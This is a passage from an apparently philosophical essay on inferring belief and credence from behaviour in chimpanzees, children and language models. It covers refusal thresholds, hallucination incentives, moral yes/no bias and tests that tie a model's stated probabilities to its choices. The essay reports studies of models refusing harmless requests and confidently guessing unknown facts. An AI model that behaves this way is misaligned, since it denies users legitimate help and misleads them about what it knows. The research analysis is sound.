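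Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, reply with an experiment in which chimpanzees could change their minds only after committing to a choice. Nine zoo chimpanzees chose between two cups, one of which hid a grape. The experimenter then replaced the other cup with half a grape and let them choose again. On average across individuals, the chimpanzees swapped their cup for the half grape on about 11 per cent of trials when they had seen the grape being hidden and 53 per cent when a screen had blocked their view. If they had treated their guesses as fact, they should have kept their cups equally often in both cases.

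A chimpanzee that gave its cup an even chance of holding the grape, and valued a whole grape twice as much as half a grape, would have no reason to prefer either option. The average of 53 per cent fits this, but the individual rates after a hidden baiting ranged from 8 to 92 per cent. As with Ada and Ben, the choices alone do not show whether an animal that usually swapped was less confident in its guess than one that rarely did, or disliked risk more.

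Because the chimpanzees might have learned to associate the screen with missing food, Jones and Call used it in every trial of a second experiment and varied the number of cups. The animals swapped on about 11 per cent of trials with one cup and 37 per cent with two. The screen cannot explain this difference, but animals familiar with such games could have learned that food is often missing when there are two cups.

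A later experiment is harder to explain this way. After a chimpanzee had chosen a cup, the experimenter lifted the other one and removed a grape or pretended to remove one. The animals took the half grape on about 71 per cent of trials when the other cup had held the grape, but on only 13 per cent when it had been empty. They had learned nothing directly about their own cup, so they must have treated the contents of one cup as relevant to the other. An earlier version gave weaker results, perhaps because the experimenter put the half grape exactly where the other cup had been. Jones and Call note that the apes may have adjusted a probability rather than made a logical deduction, but either would be evidence of belief.

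Apes also look for more information after making a choice. In a study by O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes and children chose between two boxes containing rewards of different sizes. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show the rewards through lenses that made them look larger or smaller. When the new view conflicted with their choice, apes and five-year-olds peeked in from above before choosing again, while three-year-olds did not, according to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review. Chimpanzees ignored the conflict when a partner who knew what was in the boxes pointed to the other one, so their checking depended on the source of the conflicting evidence.

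### Covering both exits

The psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a task in which taking a precaution seems to require thinking of two possibilities at once. An experimenter drops a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it may come out of either arm. An animal can be sure of catching it only by putting a hand under each exit. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare*, a paper on the task in children, notes that covering both exits takes almost no extra effort and that each outcome has a 50 per cent chance. An animal that covers only one exit therefore cannot have done so because it thought the other too unlikely to be worth covering.

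By the age of four, children usually cover both exits from the first trial. Two-year-olds and apes mostly cover one and miss the treat about half the time. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024) reports that 5 of the 14 apes and monkeys Redshaw and Suddendorf had tested covered both exits at some point without having seen it done, but all five later went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf take this to mean that the animals never understood why two hands were better. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) found that elephants tested alone did about as well as two-year-old children.

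Some researchers think the difficulty is physical, and covering two exits may be awkward. In an independent study, chimpanzees spontaneously covered both exits on only 24.4 per cent of trials even when two treats fell at once down parallel tubes. But they did so on only 3.4 per cent of trials when a single treat might fall from either tube, and awkwardness does not explain that difference.

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, used a movement that chimpanzees find easier. They hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each on a platform, and ran a single rope through both platforms. A chimpanzee got both containers if it pulled both ends of the rope, but lost one container for good if it pulled only one end. Six chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when the containers were covered than when they could see inside. In a second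 experiment, nine chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they had not watched the food being hidden, although this difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044).

The chimpanzees were less likely to open the second container if they had found food in the first, which suggests they were not simply hoping for two pieces of apple. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that an animal must represent both possibilities at the same time to act in this way. Jones and Call suggest a simpler explanation. By pulling both ends, a chimpanzee keeps both containers available to search, and it need not imagine what is in either until it looks. It would only have to follow a rule of keeping hold of every container when it has not seen the food.

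Engelmann's group used the tube again in 2023, this time dropping a stone that could tip food off either of two platforms unless a chimpanzee held them steady. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 72 per cent of trials when the tube was forked and the stone could hit either one, but also on 49 per cent of trials when the tube was straight and the stone could hit only one. Redshaw and Suddendorf point out that an animal that simply wants both rewards would hold both platforms, without thinking that the stone must fall on one side or the other. The forked tube's second exit may also have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to the second reward.

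In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agree that the number of exits could have affected the results, but point out that the rope experiment did not have this flaw. They also acknowledge that chimpanzees seem to consider alternatives in some tasks and not in others. They propose that researchers on both sides design experiments together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

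Animals did better in the newest study of the tube task than in earlier ones. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) gave 21 chimpanzees 18 trials each, alone. Eleven covered both exits at least once, four did so on at least half their trials, and one did so every time. They had already watched treats fall from each side but had not practised covering two exits. After sessions in pairs, eight of them used both hands on at least half their trials alone. An animal that uses both hands on every trial has not learned to do so by trial and error during the task. But it may still be putting a hand wherever there is an opening, which Redshaw and Suddendorf admit could also explain the success of some children.

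Young children provide clearer evidence of guesses being taken for facts. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022) hid one coin in a single chest and another in one of a pair. A child who wanted a coin should have picked the single chest, but three-year-olds did so only about 60 per cent of the time. They might have been choosing a side at random, so the researchers asked other children which chest to throw away, and those children chose one of the pair about 89 per cent of the time. When a third group threw away one of the pair and then chose between the two remaining chests, they picked the single chest about half the time. They seem to have decided which of the pair was empty and then been as sure of the other as they were of the single chest.

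In a similar task, chimpanzees choose the certain container 51 per cent of the time. We cannot conclude from this alone that they make the same mistake, because without a throwing-away test we cannot rule out that they are choosing a side at random. Jones and Call's apes valued a single cup more than one of a pair when the alternative was half a grape, so chimpanzees can respond to the difference in at least some situations.

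An animal may also have some access to two possibilities without understanding how they are related. Redshaw and Suddendorf cite evidence that activity in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, switches between two possible paths several times a second. In *Thinking about possibilities*, Redshaw and Ganea (2022) suggest that infants may likewise have implicit access to two possibilities without being able to reason about them. Such an animal would not be agnostic in the sense of having no view, but it also could not hold the pedestrian's belief that a car might be coming.

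### Giving up a reason

An animal following a cautious rule acts in a certain way when it gets a certain signal, while an animal with a belief should also revise that belief when it learns that the signal was misleading. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, *Science*, 2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds in this way. The chimpanzees received a clue that one box held food and later a clue that another box did. A strong clue might be seeing the food, and a weaker one hearing something move when an experimenter shook the box. The chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the new clue was weaker and switched when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted.

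A simple rule, such as always trusting sight over hearing, could produce much of this behaviour, because an animal following it would keep to the better clue whatever order the clues came in. The last and most complicated of the five experiments is more revealing. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a chimpanzee hearing something rattle in one box and taking it for an apple. When the experimenter pulls out a stone, the chimpanzee switches to the other box, which had seemed less promising.

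Some invented numbers show why the switch is reasonable. Suppose the apple is at first equally likely to be in either box, the rattle is eight times as likely if the apple is in the first box as if it is in the second, and a faint clue favours the second box by two to one. The odds are then 8 to 2 that the apple is in the first box, a probability of 0.8. Once the stone accounts for the rattle, only the faint clue remains, and that probability falls to one third. The animal should now choose the second box, even though it has learned nothing new about that box.

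Schleihauf and her co-authors conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent evidence and evaluate it reflectively. She told ScienceAlert that responding to reasons in this way means being aware of why one holds a belief. The experiment is good evidence of a belief that depends on evidence, but the claim about awareness goes beyond what it shows. In the example, the calculation involves only apples, stones and rattles, so an animal could make the right choice without thinking about its own beliefs. Davidson could still say that the chimpanzee has changed its expectations without grasping that it was mistaken, but he would then find it harder to explain why such an expectation should not count as a belief.

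Other animals have done less well on a related test. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (*Nonverbal Rationality?*, 2025) showed 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs two informants on screens, only one of which reliably indicated where a reward was. The informants then switched actions, giving the subjects a chance to work out which to trust. All three groups responded to unreliability, but not selectively. An animal that becomes generally warier after being misled may only be following a cautious rule. To show that it has lost a particular reason, it would have to distrust the unreliable informant and go on trusting the other.

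### What a fixed rule would miss

Suppose an omnivore refuses every food with an unfamiliar smell. If it is following a fixed rule, it will refuse them even when starving. An animal that becomes less fussy as it gets hungrier is sensitive to the stakes, but a rule with a setting for hunger would have the same effect. It would be better evidence of belief if the animal learned that a certain illness was worse than it had seemed and at once became more careful about food, water and sick companions, without separate training for each. A single estimate of the danger could explain all three changes, but if each behaviour followed its own rule, it would be a coincidence that they all changed together.

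Searching for information is also weak evidence when it is routine, as when an animal sniffs everything before eating. It is stronger evidence when the search depends on what the animal already knows. The apes that peeked into the boxes after a conflicting view did more than follow a rule of always checking, and so did the chimpanzees that left the second container shut after finding food in the first. But stopping a search after finding something does not require representing several possibilities, since a young chimpanzee looking for its mother could also stop when it found her.

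Behaviour is hardest to explain by a fixed rule when it changes after the animal learns that its evidence was misleading, even though the signal is still there. The omnivore might refuse a familiar berry because it smells strange, then watch someone put the same scent on a stone and on other berries it has eaten safely. If it were following a rule about smells, it would still refuse the berry, whereas a belief based on the smell should weaken. If the animal then ate the berry, its earlier refusal would be hard to explain as a fixed reaction to the smell.

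If it still refused, the result would be much less informative. The animal's reaction might persist after its belief had changed, much as people avoided the sugar labelled "sodium cyanide". Or the danger might be so grave that a small remaining doubt was enough to make it refuse. If the omnivore's credence that the berry was poisonous had fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, and its threshold for refusing was 0.01, it should refuse in both cases. For the chimpanzees in the *Science* experiment, however, the two possible errors were equally bad, because choosing either box wrongly meant missing the food. Even a modest change in belief could therefore show in their choices.

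## Reading beliefs off the outputs of language models

Researchers can't ask a chimpanzee which box it thinks holds the food, but they can question a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and get an answer in fluent English. That answer may not report what the model believes, because developers train models by rewarding some answers and penalising others, and the penalties are often unequal. The answer may instead be a precaution, as when a forecaster overstates the chance of rain.

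### How training shapes an answer

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until it has written an answer. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust billions of numbers inside it so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities.

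Nothing in the text used to pretrain language models is marked true or false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out an obscure person's birthday from anything else. It still supplies a date because it has learned that one belongs in the sentence. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

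The probabilities can still be a good guide to how often the model is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, answers that the model gave a probability of 0.7 were right about 70 per cent of the time. After further training, the probabilities matched the model's accuracy less closely.

That further training, called post-training, includes a stage in which the model writes answers and people or other programs score them. Developers then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores act as penalties for errors. Suppose a model internally estimates the probability that a request is dangerous. If it loses 19 points for helping with a dangerous request and 1 point for refusing a harmless one, it scores best by refusing whenever its estimate is above 0.05. If the larger penalty rises to 99 points,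 the threshold falls to 0.01. To score best on a request with an estimate of 0.03, the model would answer under the first scheme and refuse under the second, although its estimate is the same. If it instead lost 4 points for refusing a harmless request and 1 point for helping with a dangerous one, it would score best by helping unless its estimate was above 0.8.

Unequal penalties can therefore make a model cautious or bold without changing what it represents as true. But training could also inflate the model's estimate and leave its threshold unchanged, as in the smoke alarm that doubled its readings, or teach the model to refuse whenever it meets certain words. The scoring wouldn't prevent this, because the developers would see much the same refusals in each case and give them the same scores.

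### Refusing harmless requests

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program. Paul Röttger and colleagues included questions like this in XSTest (2024), a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They tested Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, on these requests. It refused 38 per cent outright when given Meta's standard instructions, which stressed safety, and 14 per cent without them.

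The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the extra refusals cannot come from a difference in what it had learned about Python. The instructions may have lowered its threshold for refusing. While they were in its context, they may also have raised something like its credence that the requests were dangerous.

Newer models also refuse harmless requests, to varying degrees. Cui and colleagues (2025) compared many models on the OR-Bench benchmark and found that those that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing. If they differed mainly in how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the models that refused more harmful requests should have refused fewer harmless ones.

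A model may refuse a request without estimating how dangerous it is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about a request or react to a learned trigger. They make a similar distinction between animals that deceive. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. If the dog whined only when its owner seemed likely to fall for it, that would suggest it was responding to what the owner believed.

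The same kind of test works on refusals. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a process but explains how to stop one, it is probably reacting to the word "kill". If it refuses both until the user mentions that the computer is his own, it is responding to a fact that affects how dangerous the request is. Neither refusal would show that the model believed the user meant harm.

### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

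Penalties can also make a model guess too readily. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. If we took each date as a belief, we would have to say that the model's belief changed twice for no reason.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such answers to the way developers test their models. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on those tests guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score about −0.99 on average.

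OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of this work for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show what each model would score on 100 questions if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost zero, one or three points.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
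| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score if errors lose nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if errors lose 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if errors lose 3 points | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only when wrong answers lose no points. It answered 99% of the questions, but that is not enough to show that it believed all of those answers. The two models differ in many ways besides how readily they guess, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from penalties in training.

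A later experiment keeps the model the same and changes only the stated penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a right answer gains 1 and declining to answer scores 0, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how answers to the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA would be scored. The penalties for a wrong answer were 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The researchers described the scoring to the models as partial credit for declining, which creates the same incentives. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose.

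The models also scored higher when they were told the rule. Under a one-point penalty, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 points a question when the rule was unstated and 0.22 when it was stated. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18. The models had not been retrained or given new facts, so they had most likely become more selective about when to answer. This is good evidence that many of the original answers were guesses that the models would have withheld under a different rule.

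Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to decline every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three in four of their answers were right. A model might answer too often because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it estimates the chance correctly but answers even when it is below the threshold. The scores fit either explanation, as Ada's and Ben's covered seedlings did.

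### Leaning towards "no"

People also ask models for moral advice, and the wording of the question can reverse the advice they get. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model would answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first of its four experiments had 285 American participants, according to PsyPost, and the second had 490. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant taking the opposite course. In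 the last experiment, the researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

If a model answers "no" to both questions, the user still doesn't know whether to help the roommate. The model might tend to reject whatever is proposed, which could be a policy of moral caution. But it might also favour the word "no", or whichever option is listed second. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these possibilities using 20 moral dilemmas, ten newer models and 1.35 million trials.

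Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Huang calculates two quantities:

- *p*₊ − *p*₋ measures the effect of the question's form. It is 0 if the form makes no difference and −1 if the model always answers "no".
- *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 measures how far the model supports the action, from −1 to 1.

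Suppose a model answers "yes" 20 per cent of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90 per cent of the time when asked whether it opposes the action. Its "yes" rates are then 0.2 and 0.1. Their sum minus 1 is −0.7, which shows a strong bias towards answering "no". Their difference is only 0.1, so the model is almost neutral about the action.

When "yes" came first on the page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect of form in the study, −0.91. Huang also printed "no" first, which separated this effect into a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and one of −0.21 towards the second option. With neutral labels such as A and B, Sonnet leaned towards affirming by only 0.04, which is not clearly different from zero. The estimates for Sonnet rest on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned, but they give little support to the idea that its "no" expressed moral caution.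 The effect of form also shrank by 0.70 when the model wrote out some reasoning before answering.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, showed almost no lean towards either word. But with neutral labels, it leaned 0.42 towards answering in the affirmative, whether the question asked if it approved of the action or opposed it. Someone who only compared the answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" would have missed this and judged Luna nearly free of bias.

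Huang's mathematical model resembles a shifting decision threshold. He estimates a model's support for an action, θ, from ratings on scales instead of yes-or-no answers. The wording then adds or subtracts an amount *m*, and *s* measures how gradually the answers change as support rises:

*p*± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)).

With *m* = −0.4, *s* = 0.2 and θ = 0.1, the probability of endorsing the action is 0.18 under one wording and 0.92 under the other. With θ = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.92 and nearly 1. The wording therefore matters most when the model is close to undecided. The parameter *m* could reflect a bias in the answer alone, or a brief change in the model's judgement caused by the question. The fit does not distinguish between these, much as a perceptual bias and a moved cut-off produced the same answers in the Müller-Lyer simulation.

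A model asked to answer in ordinary prose doesn't have to choose between "yes" and "no". Huang collected about 23,000 answers this way, and 97.5 per cent took a definite side according to both of the models he used to classify them. The sides taken also correlated well with the ratings, typically at 0.87. The models he tested seem to have had fairly stable moral leanings that a single yes-or-no question could hide.

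### Questionnaires whose results depend on the format

Researchers have given language models many political and moral questionnaires designed for people, and have reported, for example, that a model is left-wing or values fairness highly. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work that asked models to choose between two moral options. They found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the responses, and concluded that the earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold.

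*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examines how language models answer the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 statements and offers no neutral option. Researchers usually have to press models to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when nobody forced them to choose, and differently again when they could write freely. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced a choice and how they phrased the statements.

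These results discredit conclusions based on one format, but they do not show that the models lack stable leanings. Huang's ratings ran from −1 to 1 and typically varied by only about 0.14 between formats that should have given the same result, while some yes-or-no answers almost reversed. A model may also give unstable answers to a political statement because it is close to neutral about it, and it could then appear left-wing in one format and right-wing in another.

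### Hedging about consciousness

Many chatbots, when asked whether they are conscious, reply that nobody knows. This reply may reflect their developers' instructions rather than agnosticism. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them not to confidently claim or deny that they are conscious, and to say that the matter is under debate if a user presses them. DeepMind gave its 2022 research chatbot Sparrow a rule against claiming to have feelings or opinions. Someone who took both companies' chatbots at their word would conclude that OpenAI's are agnostic about their feelings and that Sparrow is sure it has none, but the difference may lie only in the rules.

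A developer has reason to prefer that a chatbot hedge about whether it is conscious. A chatbot that wrongly claims to be conscious may mislead lonely users, and one that wrongly denies it may lead people to ignore a being that can suffer. Saying the question is open avoids both errors, just as Leah avoided a wrong "yes" or "no" by writing "unsure" on her survey form when she was nearly certain the bird was not a hawk.

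A model that hedges about whether it is conscious may treat the question as open, may consistently favour an answer in its other outputs, or may only have learned what to write when the question comes up. Asking for free prose helps less here than it did with moral dilemmas, because the model may have learned to produce a whole paragraph. A researcher could instead describe an unnamed system built in the same way and ask the model how likely that system is to be conscious. If the model hedged about itself but gave a firm answer about the other system, the hedge would look like a rule about self-description. If it hedged about both, and its answers shifted sensibly as the researcher added arguments and evidence, the case that the model is agnostic would be stronger.

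Training a model to express agnosticism is not by itself evidence that the model isn't agnostic. A student may suspend judgement about free will because a teacher trained her to see the difficulties. Whether the model is agnostic depends on whether the training changed how it handles the question or only the sentences it produces when asked.

### Whether there is a believer

All these cases are open to the objection that a model's outputs reflect only a trained policy. One answer comes from interpretationists, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman (2025) on their view. Interpretationists consider how well a belief predicts what the model does, not how the model acquired its dispositions. Parents and teachers also shape people's beliefs with praise and correction. If supposing that a model believes something lets us predict what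 it will do in situations unlike its training, an interpretationist will say that the policy is how the model comes to have the belief, so the two explanations do not compete.

Interpretationists can accept this reply without taking every output at face value. If a model believed that its user should not leave the call to help the roommate, it should answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. It answers "no" to both. The belief predicts its answers badly, so the interpretationist has no reason to attribute it. Refusals and guesses are harder to interpret, because an interpreter has to look at other behaviour to separate the model's estimates from its desires.

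Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They don't first adopt a theory of mind, but start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or made a suggestion. They take answering a question as evidence of knowledge, and knowing something involves believing it. Some object that a model is just a program that predicts words. Cappelen and Dever reply that a low-level description does not rule out a higher-level one, since people have opinions even though their brains are masses of cells exchanging signals. They also point out that people are still thinkers when they make things up or reason badly.

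Cappelen and Dever's starting point is less secure where training rewards guessing. The model that gave three birthdays, for example, answered each time without knowing the answer. They can reply that a student who bluffs in an exam still knows many other things. That seems right, but then an answer is good evidence of belief only if there is some reason to think it was not a bluff.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and that we can talk about what the character believes without supposing that the model believes it. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions about it. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may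 name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The chatbot only kept its answers consistent with one another, without settling on an object at the start as an honest human player would.

Defenders of role play can accept that a model's outputs follow a trained policy, because on their account training determines which character the model plays and how well. A cautious assistant and a reckless one could then draw on the same stored information. The account is most convincing when repeated replies vary, as in the object and birthday examples. It is less convincing when the user asks for the capital of France, because the answer stays the same however often the user asks and whichever honest character the model plays. Shanahan and his co-authors accept that a model can contain information of this kind, so they and the interpretationists may disagree mainly about whether to call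 it belief.

David Chalmers tries to avoid that dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour makes sense when we assume it has the belief, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He answers the objection about training by saying that a quasi-belief doesn't depend on where the behaviour came from or whether the system is conscious. He also argues that a model thoroughly trained to behave as an assistant is not merely pretending to be one. Attributing a quasi-belief to a chatbot is easier to defend than attributing a belief, but it may leave open whether the chatbot is sincere when it hedges about its own consciousness.

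### The model, the conversation or the persona

Suppose one user asks a model to play a Victorian doctor who thinks bad air causes cholera, while another asks it directly about cholera and is told that bacteria cause it. If beliefs belong to the model, it either contradicts itself or is pretending in one of the conversations, but if they belong to personas, the doctor and the assistant disagree. Smolin and Wilder describe these two possibilities and a third, that a belief belongs to an individual instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. They cite Beckmann and Butlin (2026), Chalmers, and Goldstein and Lederman for the distinction. Chalmers thinks that what we talk to when we use a chatbot is closer to an instance than to the model.

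Whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation seems to depend on the kind of information. The cause of cholera is stored in the weights, which every conversation shares. If a user mentions that her train leaves at six, only her conversation contains that fact, so it would be odd to say that the model believes it in every conversation. The trained penalties also work through the shared weights, so a tendency to refuse or to guess could belong to the model even if the beliefs involved belong to a single conversation.

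Smolin and Wilder tried to make the question measurable. They let a model reason partway through a case, had it continue from that point several times, and compared the resulting estimates. The estimates changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so they found it sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the underlying model's. They do not claim to have settled whether beliefs belong to the instance or the model. A researcher could apply the same comparison to personas by checking how far the doctor's estimates on other medical questions differ from the assistant's.

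Whether beliefs belong to a model or to its individual instances matters when researchers accuse a model of lying. Smith and colleagues argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes instead of persuading it to say something false, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be honest in both. If beliefs belong to instances, the contradiction is no more evidence of a lie than a disagreement between two people. To show that an instance was lying, a researcher would need evidence of what it believed in that same conversation.

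## Testing whether a language model's answers and choices share one belief

A researcher can put the same case to a language model hundreds of times, and no answer affects the next unless she leaves it in the conversation. She can also change the stakes and ask again at once, whereas an observer needed several mornings with the same forecast to put bounds on the courier's credence in rain. Smolin and Wilder used repeated questioning to test whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can account for a model's answers to many different questions about one case.

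### One number behind sixteen answers

They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small model made by Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model got 500 cases in each of three domains:

- A case in the medical domain described a patient from an American health survey, who might have chronic kidney disease.
- A case in the social domain was a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are. The model had to judge whether a particular player was one.
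- A case in the scientific domain described a survey experiment with two conditions, and the model had to judge whether the average result was higher in the first.

The model gave 16 answers about each case. For a patient, three answers rated how likely the disease was: a number between 0 and 1, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One was a yes-or-no decision about whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were the same decision with the stakes spelled out in one of three ways. Four prompts set the threshold for screening at a 33.3, 20, 10 or 5 per cent probability of disease. Four described missing the disease as 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as screening a healthy person. Four offered a bet that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. By the threshold formula, a miss that is nine times as bad and a bet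 that wins nine points both give a threshold of 10 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder then looked for a number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, that would predict all 16 answers. For every yes-or-no question they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of *z*),

where β is positive, so that "yes" becomes more likely as *z* rises. The values of α and β depend on the question but are the same for every patient, while *z* depends on the patient but is the same for every question. The model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when the log-odds of *z* equal −α/β, and that point is its inferred decision threshold. If α is 4.4 and β is 2, for example, the threshold is about 0.10. The model would then recommend screening about 84 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2 and about 18 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.05.

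Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases, then tested predictions on cases they had held back. They worked out *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly orders two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores were between about 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for the weaker ones.

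When Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula without one way of describing the stakes, or without a whole domain, the predictions for the best models remained accurate. So someone who had never seen such a model bet could predict its bets from its other decisions. Giving each case a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. A second number might have helped if, say, the models had been extra careful with some patients for reasons unrelated to how likely the disease was.

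For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance, measured above chance, that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other answers.

### What this says about credence and caution

The study can separate a model's credence from its threshold because the credence should change only with the patient and the threshold only with the question. If a model gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of disease, it should recommend screening at thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent but not at 20 or 33.3, and its recommendation should change at the same point when the prompt describes errors or bets.

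GPT-5.6 Terra's inferred thresholds were close to the ones in its instructions. Those of two weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, were further off, with Gemma's the furthest. The weaker models' thresholds also depended on how the prompt described the stakes. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since an agent that dislikes gambling would do the same. In such a model, the estimate of the danger seems to stay the same while the threshold for acting on it changes.

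The method is less informative about a shift that affects every framing equally. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of *z* by assuming that, on average, it equals the probability the model states. Suppose a model states 20 per cent whenever it acts on an estimate of 10 per cent, much as The Weather Channel overstated small chances of rain. If told to act once the probability reached 10 per cent, it would appear to wait until 20 per cent, and an observer could not tell whether it was exaggerating in its reports or reluctant to act. If it also used the exaggerated figure for its decisions, its reports and decisions would be consistent. Only a count of how many patients were really ill would reveal the error, as a count of passing cars would for Ruth.

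All four thresholds were also below one half, so a miss was always the worse error. These results don't show whether the same number would predict a model's choices when acting needlessly may be worse, as with a risky operation. Every prompt also asked the model to write out its reasoning first, so it could estimate the probability in words each time and compare it with the stated rule. That is easier than being consistent when nobody has mentioned the stakes.

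The estimate can depend on that reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models continue from five different passages of reasoning about the same case. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which passage the model was continuing. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same passage than from those stated after a different one. A model may therefore have no precise credence about a patient until it reasons about the case, and it may reach a different credence next time.

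Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. They claim only that assuming a model has beliefs helps predict what it will do. An interpretationist needs little more than that, but someone who shares Cohen's view of belief as a disposition to feel will want a different kind of evidence.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

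The results of earlier experiments were much less orderly. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by reading the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer, or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer was the same.

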